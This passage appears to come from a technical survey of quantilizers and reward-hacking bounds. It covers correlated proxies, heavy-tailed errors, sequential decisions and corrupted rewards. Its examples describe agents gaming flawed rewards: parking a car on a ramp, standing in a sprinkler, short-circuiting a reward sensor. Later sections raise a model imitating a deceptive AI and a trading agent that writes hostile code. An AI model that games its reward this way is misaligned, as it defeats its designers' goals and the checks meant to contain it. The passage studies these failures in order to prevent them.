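Designers may find it easier to say how well a proxy tracks the goal than to quantify its errors. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. A score counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the behaviour of a trusted base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. Requiring r to be positive excludes scores that were poor guides from the start, such as the true reward with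 its sign reversed.

Their main theorem is another use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let u and v be the proxy and the true reward after subtracting their averages under the base policy and dividing by their standard deviations. The difference u − rv then has a variance of 1 − r², so its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²) when the agent departs from the base policy. Rearranging gives

E<sub>P</sub>[v] ≥ (E<sub>P</sub>[u] − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

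For a 10% quantilizer with a bell-shaped proxy, E<sub>P</sub>[u] is 1.75 and χ² is 9. At a correlation of 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.50, so the quantilizer beats imitation by at least about half a standard deviation of true reward. At a correlation of 0.5, the right-hand side is about −1.69, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

Liu and colleagues later found the exact worst case, which is

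r E<sub>P</sub>[u] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E<sub>P</sub>[u]²).

It raises the two figures to 0.52 and −1.23. Both formulas become positive at the same correlation, which is 0.81 for the 10% quantilizer and 0.96 for a 1% quantilizer. On a bell curve, the lowest such correlation for any q is 0.60, for a 50% quantilizer.

A gentler rule than a quantilizer can do better when the correlation is weak. Suppose an agent picks each of the hundred plans with probability proportional to the plan's score minus one. At r = 0.5, this rule guarantees an improvement of 0.29 standard deviations, whereas the best quantilizer guarantees almost zero. A quantilizer treats all the plans it keeps alike, so it departs from γ further than its gain in score justifies under this assumption.

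A correlation also leaves out information that designers may have. In the original hundred-plan example, with the single loss on plan 100, the correlation is about 0.79. The correlation bound guarantees nothing for the 10% quantilizer in this case, but knowing that the average absolute error is 2 is enough to guarantee an improvement of 27 points.

### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on their theorem in five simulated tasks. In each, they trained agents on a flawed proxy and measured the true reward. In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the agent parks a car on the ramp forever so traffic on the motorway never has to slow down.

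One of the other agents sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, and its proxy omits political costs. Another gives insulin to a simulated patient, and its proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A third writes answers to prompts, and its proxy comes from a small reward model instead of a much larger one. The fourth waters tomatoes, and its proxy counts them as watered when the agent stands in a sprinkler.

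The researchers compared KL and chi-squared penalties. They applied each penalty separately to the agent's actions in a given situation and to its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
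|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every task, training without a penalty did worse than the base policy, and training with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy did better. But much of this penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty comes from using occupancy. In the insulin task, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, nearly as good as the chi-squared penalty's −47.6.

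The language-model task tests only the choice of divergence, because each prompt requires one decision and the two kinds of penalty are therefore the same. The main advantage of the chi-squared penalty there was reliability. In all five runs with that penalty, another language model chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 52% to 54% of the time. With the KL penalty, the figure ranged from 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

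These results are somewhat biased in the method's favour, because the researchers chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which designers normally cannot see. Liu and colleagues make this criticism and choose r by worst-case reward instead, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to set r. They also found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited situations that the base policy never reached, where no correlation offers protection. The earlier method uses a neural network to estimate the probability ratios, and training that network for longer reduced the problem.

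### Heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL limit

Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour during training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. However small the limit on the KL divergence, a model can stay within it and have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward but no more true utility than the original model.

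Suppose, for example, that errors under γ are at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x², so that they average 2. A rule raises the probability of errors above one million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000, and otherwise imitates γ. Errors of that size average two million, so the expected error rises by about 200. The KL divergence is only about 0.0017, because its main term is the new probability, one in 10,000, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which is about 18.

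A quantilizer with the same KL divergence discards about 0.2% of γ, and its expected error cannot exceed 2.01. The other rule makes the extreme errors 100 million times as likely as they are under γ, which any useful ratio cap forbids. The cap's guarantee requires only that the average error under γ be finite, so it holds here even though the variance is infinite and the chi-squared bound gives no guarantee.

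Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that draws at random from all actions above a threshold, which is a quantilizer. They show what happens as q approaches 0 when the errors are independent of true utility. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, the agent's expected true utility returns to that of imitation. If the errors have very thin tails and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit. The ratio cap prevents a disaster at any given q, but it does not guarantee that a small q is useful.

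When errors can depend on true utility, thin tails alone do not guarantee an improvement. In one example, true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true utility, yet the highest scores all come from mediocre actions with large errors, and expected true utility returns to zero. This is consistent with the sub-Gaussian bound, which guarantees an improvement only when the errors are small compared with the spread of scores.

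To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers measured the rewards that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The distributions looked mostly thin-tailed. The researchers also searched for and found texts with extreme rewards, but these were so improbable under the original language model that exploiting them would have required a large KL divergence for very little reward. These results are reassuring about current KL penalties, but the tests measured the tails of the reward, not of its errors. Also, a sample of 30,000 texts contains only about three from the top ten-thousandth.

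### How selective can an agent be?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same question by looking at the average value of the true goal among the top fraction of options ranked by proxy, the pool a quantilizer draws from. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, this average keeps rising as the fraction shrinks. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has an exponential tail, the average levels off. If the error follows a power law, the average first rises and then falls back to where it started.

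For errors with such heavy tails, they suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than √(1/r² − 1), the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. A correlation r of 0.9 would then justify keeping about the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since in one of their examples selection becomes harmful only at about one in four million. But it gives designers who suspect heavy tails a starting point for choosing q.

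Errors that depend on the goal can make selection worse than imitation. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the goal averages 1 and options with a low goal tend to have large errors. They find that the expected goal falls to zero as the proxy threshold rises, and falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. The tail makes no difference if the strength of selection is measured by q instead of the threshold. For small q, the average goal in the top fraction q is about q, so a 1% quantilizer would get about 0.01 where imitation gets 1.

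### Small errors and large regret

The *regret* of an agent is the gap between the best true utility available and the true utility it achieves. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward correlates highly with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour if its average squared error there is low compared with the variance of the true reward. But a low average error does not ensure low regret. Suppose a reward model scores all but one of a million equally likely plans perfectly, and overrates that one by 100. The average squared error is only 0.01, but a maximiser may choose the overrated plan and lose 100.

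El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail at lower values. As the selected fraction approaches zero, the average value of the goal falls without limit.

A ratio cap prevents this for any fixed q. If m is the average squared error under γ, the quantilizer's expected error is at most √(m/q). For a 10% quantilizer choosing among the million plans, this bound is 0.32. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, the 10% quantilizer's average goal value can be at most three standard deviations of the error below that of imitation, however heavy the tails are.

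The cap limits losses relative to imitation, but not regret. As in the example of the cure for cancer, a quantilizer can reliably choose a superb plan only if q is as small as the probability that imitation would produce that plan. For a one-in-a-million plan, the average squared error would then have to be below 0.00000001 to keep the limit on the expected error below 0.1.

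## Does the guarantee survive many decisions in a row?

The guarantees so far cover a single decision. A trading program or a robot makes thousands, and if it quantilizes each one separately, the probability ratios multiply. For n decisions that are independent under γ,

(Q(a<sub>1</sub>)/γ(a<sub>1</sub>)) × … × (Q(a<sub>n</sub>)/γ(a<sub>n</sub>)) ≤ (1/q)<sup>n</sup>.

For a 10% quantilizer, the cap is 10 for one decision, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. The limit on expected cost grows just as fast.

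An agent can reach this limit without doing anything that looks strange. Suppose a plant has ten safety checks, and its staff skip each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. An accident happens only if someone skips all ten. Because skipping a check saves time and the proxy utility rewards speed, a 10% quantilizer that decides about each check separately will skip every one. This makes certain an accident that has a probability of one in 10 billion under γ.

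### One decision at a time or all at once

Designers can avoid this decay by treating the whole sequence as a single action. For tasks with many steps, Carey defines an action as a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and adds up the rewards over the whole task. The agent then quantilizes once, over policies, so the cap is 1/q however many decisions follow.

Taylor compared the two approaches in 2015 using two simple games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. Under γ, every number is equally likely. With q = 12.5%, an agent that quantilizes the games separately draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. An agent that quantilizes them jointly draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

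Now suppose that only pairs with both numbers above 0.875 are costly. Such a pair comes up once in 64 draws from γ. The separate quantilizer produces one every time, so its expected cost is 64 times that of γ. The joint quantilizer produces such a pair once in eight draws, so its expected cost is only 8 times that of γ.

| Rule | Expected total score | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 1 |
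| Joint quantilizing, q = 12.5% | 1.67 | 8 |
| Separate quantilizing, q = 12.5% | 1.875 | 64 |
| Joint quantilizing, q = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64 |

The separate quantilizer scores higher than the joint one with the same q, but it takes much more risk. At an equal cap of 64, the joint quantilizer scores higher, as Taylor's optimality theorem requires. The difference is tiny, so quantilizing separately here is almost the same as quantilizing jointly with a much smaller q than the designers chose.

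Over a long task, joint quantilizing gives up most of the possible gain in score. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent decisions, and the scores for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of only 10, because good and bad luck partly cancel. A joint 10% quantilizer raises the total by about 17.5, while applying a 10% quantilizer to each decision separately raises it by about 175. The gain from joint quantilizing is larger if good decisions tend to occur together under γ, for example because some people are consistently more skilled than others.

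Designers could also have the agent quantilize each decision separately with a very mild q. Keeping the cap for all 100 decisions at 10 requires a q of about 97.7%, so the agent would discard only the worst 2.3% of its options each time. This raises the total by about 5.5.

One reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* makes the same point about an agent that takes 100 actions in a row, each at the 99th percentile of human behaviour. Its overall behaviour is not at the 99th percentile of human policies, and it soon ends up in situations that people rarely reach, so it loses the usual guarantee. The commenter thought that moderation in each action might still have some benefit that nobody understands yet.

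### Costs that add up

The decay assumes that the cost can depend on the sequence in any way at all. In many tasks, each decision causes its own harm, and the total is just the sum:

c(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub>) = c<sub>1</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>n</sub>(a<sub>n</sub>).

The original factor of 1/q then returns. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the single-decision bound applies to each term:

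E<sub>Q</sub>[c] = Σ E<sub>Q</sub>[c<sub>i</sub>] ≤ (1/q) Σ E<sub>γ</sub>[c<sub>i</sub>] = (1/q) E<sub>γ</sub>[c].

In Taylor's two games, an agent that quantilizes in each game separately with q = 12.5% can raise an additive cost by a factor of at most 8. The optimality theorem also applies to each game, so no rule with this guarantee has a higher total score.

The total expected harm still grows with the number of decisions, but this is also true of imitation. If people cause an accident in one task out of 10,000, they will cause 0.1 accidents on average over 1,000 tasks, while a 10% quantilizer will cause at most one on average.

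Many costs fall between additive and completely general. If the cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m decisions, the same argument gives a factor of (1/q)<sup>m</sup>. For a 10% quantilizer, the factor is 100 when each term depends on at most two decisions, however long the task is. In the plant with ten safety checks, m is 10, so the factor is again 10 billion.

### When all the harm is in the pattern

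Taylor warned that it can be very dangerous to assume additive costs, and gave an example in which no single decision does any harm. Every minute, a trading program either buys or sells one share of Google, and γ gives each option a probability of 50%. Another computer adds a bit to a file after each trade, 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale. After a million trades, it runs the file as a program. If the bits happen to encode a hostile AI, this starts the AI.

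An agent that deliberately trades in this pattern raises the probability of each trade from 50% to 100%, a ratio of 2. The probability that γ would produce the whole sequence of a million trades is only 1 in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, so the ratio for the sequence is 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Designers who assumed additive costs would use only the ratio for each trade, and would conclude that the agent is at most twice as costly as random trading.

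Quantilizing each trade separately would not lead to this outcome, as Taylor pointed out, because an agent that ranks trades only by the profit each one makes has no reason to follow the code. The danger returns if the agent scores each trade by its effect on all future profits. With two equally likely options and q = 50%, a quantilizer always takes the better one. If it also looks ahead to its later choices, it maximises over the whole million trades, and would write the hostile program if doing so raised its score.

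Taylor thought that quantilizing decisions independently was usually not dangerous, but she had no limit on costs that captured this intuition. She left open whether some other limit would permit independent quantilizing but exclude the agent that writes the code.

The additive argument compares the agent with γ in the same situations, so it also requires that the agent's earlier actions not change the situations it meets later. This is true of Taylor's two games but not of a robot walking through a building. If people turn left at each of 20 junctions half of the time, they reach the room at the end of 20 left turns about once in a million attempts. A 50% quantilizer that scores left turns more highly gets there every time. If being in that room is the only cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is about a million times that of γ, although at each junction it makes no action more than twice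 as likely as γ does.

### Quantilizing in a Markov decision process

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to agents whose actions change their later situations. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of such agents in reinforcement learning. It consists of

- a set of states, such as positions in a building;
- a set of actions;
- the probability of moving to each state, given the current state and action;
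- a reward for each state.

"Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is *stationary* if those probabilities don't change over time.

Kosoy assumes that the proxy reward R overstates the true reward by an unknown penalty that depends on the state. Designers know only that the penalty averages at most η (eta) under a trusted base policy, so η serves the same purpose as k. Penalties add up over time, but the agent's actions can affect which states it visits.

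The important quantity is therefore how often a policy visits each state. Let λ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives less weight to later steps. The *visit frequency* of state s under policy π is

Z<sub>π</sub>(s) = (1 − λ) Σ<sub>n</sub> λ<sup>n</sup> × (probability of being in s at step n).

These frequencies add up to 1. When λ is close to 1, they are roughly the shares of time the agent spends in each state over the long run.

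Writing Z<sub>γ</sub> for the visit frequencies of the base policy, the guaranteed value of a policy is

average reward − η × (largest value of Z<sub>π</sub>(s)/Z<sub>γ</sub>(s) over all states s).

As in the single-decision game, the adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty where the ratio is highest. Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it has the highest guaranteed value.

If the agent could choose freely how often to visit each state, the best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states, visiting the best-rewarded fraction of the base policy's states and avoiding the rest. Usually it can't do this, because it has to pass through some states to reach others. The best policy then has no simple description as a top fraction, but the limit on the penalty still holds.

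Kosoy proved that the best policy can always be stationary with this kind of discounting. Unlike the best policy for an ordinary reward maximiser, a quantilal policy generally needs to randomise. If the base policy is stationary, the guaranteed value also converges to a finite limit as λ approaches 1, so it does not decay as the horizon grows.

Such a policy can be found by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so finding an ordinary optimal policy is a linear program (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) adds one variable, the guaranteed value. For each state that the base policy visits, a constraint keeps this value at or below the average reward minus η times that state's ratio. Other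 constraints forbid the states that the base policy never visits. The solution gives the frequency of each action in each state, and dividing each frequency by its state's total gives the policy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

### A machine with two speeds

A two-state example shows how these policies differ from separate quantilizing. A machine runs at normal speed, with a reward of 1 per minute, or at high speed, with a reward of 2 per minute. It starts at normal speed, and λ is very close to 1. Each minute, human operators have a 1% chance of switching from normal to high speed and a 49% chance of switching from high to normal. In the long run, the machine runs at high speed 2% of the time.

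Suppose a 50% quantilizer prefers high speed and makes each decision separately. When the machine is at normal speed, the agent doubles the probability of switching to high speed from 1% to 2%. When the machine is at high speed, the operators keep it there 51% of the time, which is more than half, so the agent always keeps it there. The agent therefore ends up spending almost all of its time at high speed, 50 times as much as the operators do, although it has at most doubled the probability of any action.

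If the agent spends a share f of its time at high speed, with f at least 2%, its average reward is 1 + f and the largest ratio is f/0.02. Its guaranteed value is therefore

1 + f − 50ηf.

| Policy | Time at high speed | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value, η = 0.01 | Guaranteed value, η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2% | 1.02 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 4% | 1.04 | 2 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
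| Ratio capped at 10 | 20% | 1.20 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Separate 50% quantilizing | 100% | 2.00 | 50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Running at high speed all the time is best if η is below 0.02, and imitation is best if η is above 0.02. Designers who applied the single-decision factor of 2 to the separate quantilizer at η = 0.03 would expect a guaranteed value of 1.94, but the correct value is 0.50.

The example also shows why the best policy may have to randomise. A policy that never randomises can stay at normal speed, alternate every minute, or switch up and stay there, so it spends 0%, 50% or 100% of its time at high speed. None of these matches the 2% that is best when η is above 0.02, or the caps in the table. A randomising policy can spend 20% of its time at high speed, for instance, by switching up with a probability of 10% and back with a probability of 40%.

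Two requirements limit this method in practice. The agent has to know the transition probabilities and the base policy's visit frequencies, and Kosoy left the case where it must learn about an unknown environment for future work. The penalty must also depend only on the state. The trading program could satisfy this condition if its state included the whole file of past trades, but there would then be more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, too many for an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states.

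A cap on visit frequencies restrains good departures from the base policy as well as bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this for related penalties, such as the one Laidlaw and colleagues apply to occupancy measures. In each of four small grid environments, it compared a safe policy, one trained on the flawed reward and one trained on the true reward, and looked for a penalty weight that would rank the last above the other two. In many cases, no such weight existed.

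The hacking policy usually has the higher observed reward, so a penalty can rank it below the good policy only if the hacking policy departs further from the safe policy than the good one does. Even then, the penalty may need so much weight that the safe policy ranks first. However, the test compared only three fixed policies. A policy between them might still improve on the safe one, as the penalised agents did in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues.

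### Rewards that are wrong in some states

A different approach limits how many states have a false reward instead of limiting the average error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose observed reward in each state may differ from the true reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state is called *corrupt* if they differ. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

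Without further assumptions, no agent is guaranteed to do well. For every world, there is another with the same observed rewards in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The agent can't tell them apart, so it behaves the same way in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest possible worst-case regret.

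Their main result for quantilizing therefore needs several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and at most a known number of them are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never fall into a trap.
- The agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, so at least half have a reward of 0.5 or more.

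The agent explores at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state, with equal probability, from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In the paper, q is the number of corrupt states, not the quantile parameter. Here, β (beta) is the largest possible share of corrupt states, which is the paper's q divided by the total number of states.

At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states qualify. In the worst case, all of the corrupt states are among them and have a true reward of zero. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most β/(1 − δ), and any other choice earns at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

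δ(1 − β/(1 − δ)).

This is highest when δ = 1 − √β, where it equals (1 − √β)². No agent can average more than 1, so the average regret per step, in the long run, is at most

1 − (1 − √β)².

| Share of corrupt states | Threshold δ | Largest chance of picking a corrupt state | Largest average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.36 |
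| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |

This bound is closely related to Taylor's. The base distribution gives every state the same probability, and the agent samples from at least the top √β of it, so it picks corrupt states at most 1/√β times as often as a random choice would. The bound does not weaken over time because the agent randomises only once and then sticks to its choice, but this also means that an agent that picks a corrupt state stays there forever.

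Everitt and colleagues show that other agents can fail badly under the same assumptions. An agent that maximises observed reward may settle in a corrupt state, and a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward may do the same. Once such an agent has seen every state, it usually prefers one of them, but there is another world with the same observations where that state is among the worst. With 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, either agent's average regret can reach 0.999, while the quantilizing agent's is at most about 0.09.

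These assumptions are strong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to stay in any state is typically missing outside toy problems. The assumption about traps matters more for safety. The agent visits every state while it explores, including all the corrupt ones, and the theorem counts only the reward it loses on average. If a single visit to some state could do permanent harm, the agent would do that harm before it began to quantilize. The analysis also assumes that the set of corrupt states is fixed, so it does not cover an agent that can corrupt new states by tampering with its own reward sensor.

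### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

Many reinforcement learning agents already randomise, usually to explore. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one. A *soft-max* agent can take any action, with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which neither method protects against a corrupt reward.

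Suppose an agent can reach two states. The honest state has a reward just below 1, while the corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Of the 100 available actions, one leads to the honest state and 99 lead to the corrupt one. Both agents favour the actions that lead to the corrupt state because its observed reward is slightly higher. Even an agent that acted completely at random would go there 99% of the time, so the regret is close to 1 however random the agent's choices are. The quantilizing agent with δ of at most 0.5 picks each state with a probability of 50%, which halves the regret.

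Its advantage comes entirely from drawing states instead of actions. A quantilizer whose base distribution made all 100 actions equally likely would also end up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time. Taylor's theorem would still hold, but the average hidden cost under that base distribution would be about 0.99, so the guarantee would be worthless.

Choosing evenly among states has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how designers divide the world into states. If they described the robot's position to the nearest millimetre in the shower and to the nearest metre elsewhere, most of the high-reward states would be in the shower.

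### When the agent cannot stay in one place

Most tasks require an agent to keep moving between states. Everitt and colleagues explain why an agent can fail if it handles this by sampling from policies with high observed reward instead of from states. If there are many routes into and out of a single corrupt state, many policies get their reward from it. An agent that samples among those policies is only choosing between ways to reach the same false reward.

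Their general version therefore ensures that the policies it samples from get their reward from different states. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of m states *supports* a policy at level δ if each contributes at least δ/m, so together they contribute at least δ. Suppose a policy cycles through four states and spends a quarter of its time in each. If two of them have an observed reward of 1 and the other two have 0, the first two each contribute 0.25 and support the policy at level 0.5.

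The agent then proceeds in four steps:

1. It estimates the value of every stationary policy and the contribution of each state.
2. It finds sets of states that don't overlap and that each support some policy at level δ, covering as many states as possible.
3. It picks one of the covered states at random.
4. It follows the policy supported by the set that contains this state.

A policy that draws on many states is more likely to be chosen, and it is also less exposed to corruption, since it would take very bad luck for all of its states to be corrupt. If the sets cover N states in total and at most C states are corrupt, the average regret is at most

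1 − δ(1 − C/N).

This result requires that every stationary policy settles into long-run visit frequencies that don't depend on where it starts, and that at least one supporting set exists. It no longer requires that the agent can stay put or that high rewards are common.

The guarantee is often weak. If an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, each state contributes only a little to its reward, so supporting sets may exist only for δ close to zero, and the bound on regret is then close to 1. The procedure is also far too slow to use, since a grid of 25 squares with five possible moves has 5<sup>25</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, policies that never randomise. Everitt and colleagues present the procedure for theoretical purposes only and leave a practical approximation to later research.

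They are more optimistic about some tasks. In the boat race where the program circled to hit the same targets, circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race. A quantilizing agent could therefore give up about 20% of the observed reward and choose from a large range of winning policies. An agent that could hijack its own reward signal might have to give up much more, but policies that hijack the signal may be rare because they require a very deliberate sequence of actions.

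Where designers can give the agent more information, Everitt and colleagues prefer to have it check its rewards. If it can learn about each state's reward from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2C other states, it can work out the true reward exactly. In the second case, at most C of the reports are false, so a majority vote is always right. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) relies instead on knowing that true rewards change only gradually between neighbouring states, so a false reward may stand out as a spike. Once the agent has identified the corrupt states, it can use trustworthy states nearby to calculate the lowest true reward each corrupt state could have, and train on that instead.

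## Where could a trustworthy base distribution come from?

Every guarantee so far compares the agent with the base distribution γ and assumes the agent can sample from γ exactly. Nobody can write down the distribution of actions a careful person would take. Developers would have to learn it from data or construct a substitute, and either would contain errors.

### What an error in the base distribution costs

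Write γ̂ for the distribution that the agent actually uses. The quantilizer's cap then applies to γ̂, so Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q. If γ̂ never gives an action more than r times its true probability, then

E<sub>Q</sub>[c] ≤ (r/q) E<sub>γ</sub>[c].

In the hundred-plan example, suppose that people choose plan 100 1% of the time, but the model assigns it a probability of 3% and assigns plans 1 and 2 a probability of zero. A 10% quantilizer now chooses plan 100 30% of the time. Its expected hidden cost is 60, which is 30 times the average for people. Its expected true utility falls from 75.5 to 37.2, less than the 48.5 that imitating people would achieve.

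If the model gives an action too little probability, the cost bound still holds, although the agent may miss some good options. It is a much bigger problem if the model gives probability to actions that people never take, because r is then infinite and the bound no longer holds. If these actions have a total probability of ε under the model, the quantilizer takes one of them with a probability of at most ε/q, but nothing limits their costs. If ε is as large as q, the quantilizer might take only these actions.

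Small errors also multiply when an action is a long sequence. If a language model assigns each word in a 1,000-word plan a probability that is 1% too high, the probability it assigns to the whole plan is too high by a factor of about 21,000.

Taylor's theorem still holds exactly with γ̂ in place of γ. Developers could therefore estimate k by drawing actions from the model and inspecting them, without claiming anything about people. But they would lose the main reason for trusting γ, which is long experience of how people behave. Random testing is also slow to find rare harmful actions.

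### Predicting what a person would do

Taylor suggested weighting each action by how likely a human would be to take it. One forum commenter asked Rohin Shah how this could work with good machine learning. An excellent predictor might assign nearly all the probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer almost no choice. A worse predictor would spread the probability over more actions, but that spread would reflect the quirks of the learning algorithm more than those of the person.

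Suppose the model assigns 99.9% probability to one action. A 10% quantilizer can make the alternatives at most ten times as likely, so it still takes that action at least 99% of the time. To choose other actions often, the agent needs a q of around 0.1%, and it would then select mostly from the model's mistakes.

The person could deliberately act at random to help the quantilizer, but the commenter did not see how. Shah said he had no great answer, but argued that people often fail to take a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. Developers could therefore vary the starting conditions and record how the predicted action changes. They might reorder a list of options, make the simulated person slightly warmer or colder, or have the person think of some random words first. Each variation can spoil some decisions, as changing the temperature would if the person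 were deciding whether to wear a jacket. Shah thought that such variations would be fine in most cases and that developers could choose different ones for different tasks.

Developers can also get variety by predicting what a random member of a large group would do, rather than what one particular person would do. The distribution then includes real differences in skill and judgement, but it also includes harmful actions by the group's worst members, which a quantilizer may select if they score well.

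### Prompting a generative model

Adam Jermyn considers a more practical version of this idea in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Developers train a language model on human writing and prompt it with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and is about to describe how. The model's distribution over continuations serves as γ. One weakness is that the model may imitate someone who merely believes they are good, since such a person also fits the prompt.

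Such a model is about as capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Developers can ask the model to imitate an extremely capable person instead. This improves the plans but makes bad outcomes more likely. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose valuable invention also happens to make pandemics easier to engineer. Jermyn notes that giving more power to people carries the same risk.

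The prompt also weakens the guarantee. Carey observed in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that one can regard a language model as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning on the prompt makes every text that begins with it 1/p times as likely, where p is the prompt's probability. If p is one in a billion, a text can become at most a billion times as likely as it is in ordinary human writing, and applying a 10% quantilizer to the continuations raises that limit to 10 billion. After that much selection, knowing that human writing is mostly harmless is of little use, so developers would need separate evidence about how the model behaves on that prompt.

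Jermyn worries mainly about what a quantilizer with a small q would imitate. It may imitate a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a real biologist on the best day of their life. It may also imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant, well-meaning biologist. Suppose one continuation in a million imitates such an AI and looks excellent. A 10% quantilizer would produce one at most once in 100,000 attempts, but a quantilizer with a q of one in a million might produce nothing else. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing does not make generative models much more useful for alignment, since any gain in power comes with a loss of safety.

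One commenter replied that the purpose of quantilizers is instead to be safer than systems that do not start from a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little selection. The commenter worried less about the statistical trade-off than about unsafe training data. This is a fair reply to Jermyn's conclusion, but developers still need a safe training distribution.

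Another commenter proposed improving the model in stages by adding its outputs to its training data, so that the fairly good biologist it imitates gradually gets better. Jermyn thought a smooth path might avoid a sudden switch to imitating an AI, but did not find this very comforting, because a smooth path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The caps multiply across rounds here too. If each new model imitated only the top 5% of the previous model's outputs, the cap relative to the original model would be 20 after one round and 8,000 after three.

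### Giving every option the same probability

Developers might prefer to avoid models of people. One forum suggestion was to weight each action by how little it changes what the agent could achieve later, so that γ favours low-impact actions. Trust in γ would then depend on the measure of impact. A simpler choice is a uniform distribution, which gives every action the same probability.

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggest that uniform distributions are unsafe when the options are outcomes, even though they look neutral. In one example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple. If a utility function ranks death highest, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit gives a function that favours survival. Of the six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes,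 two favour death and four favour survival.

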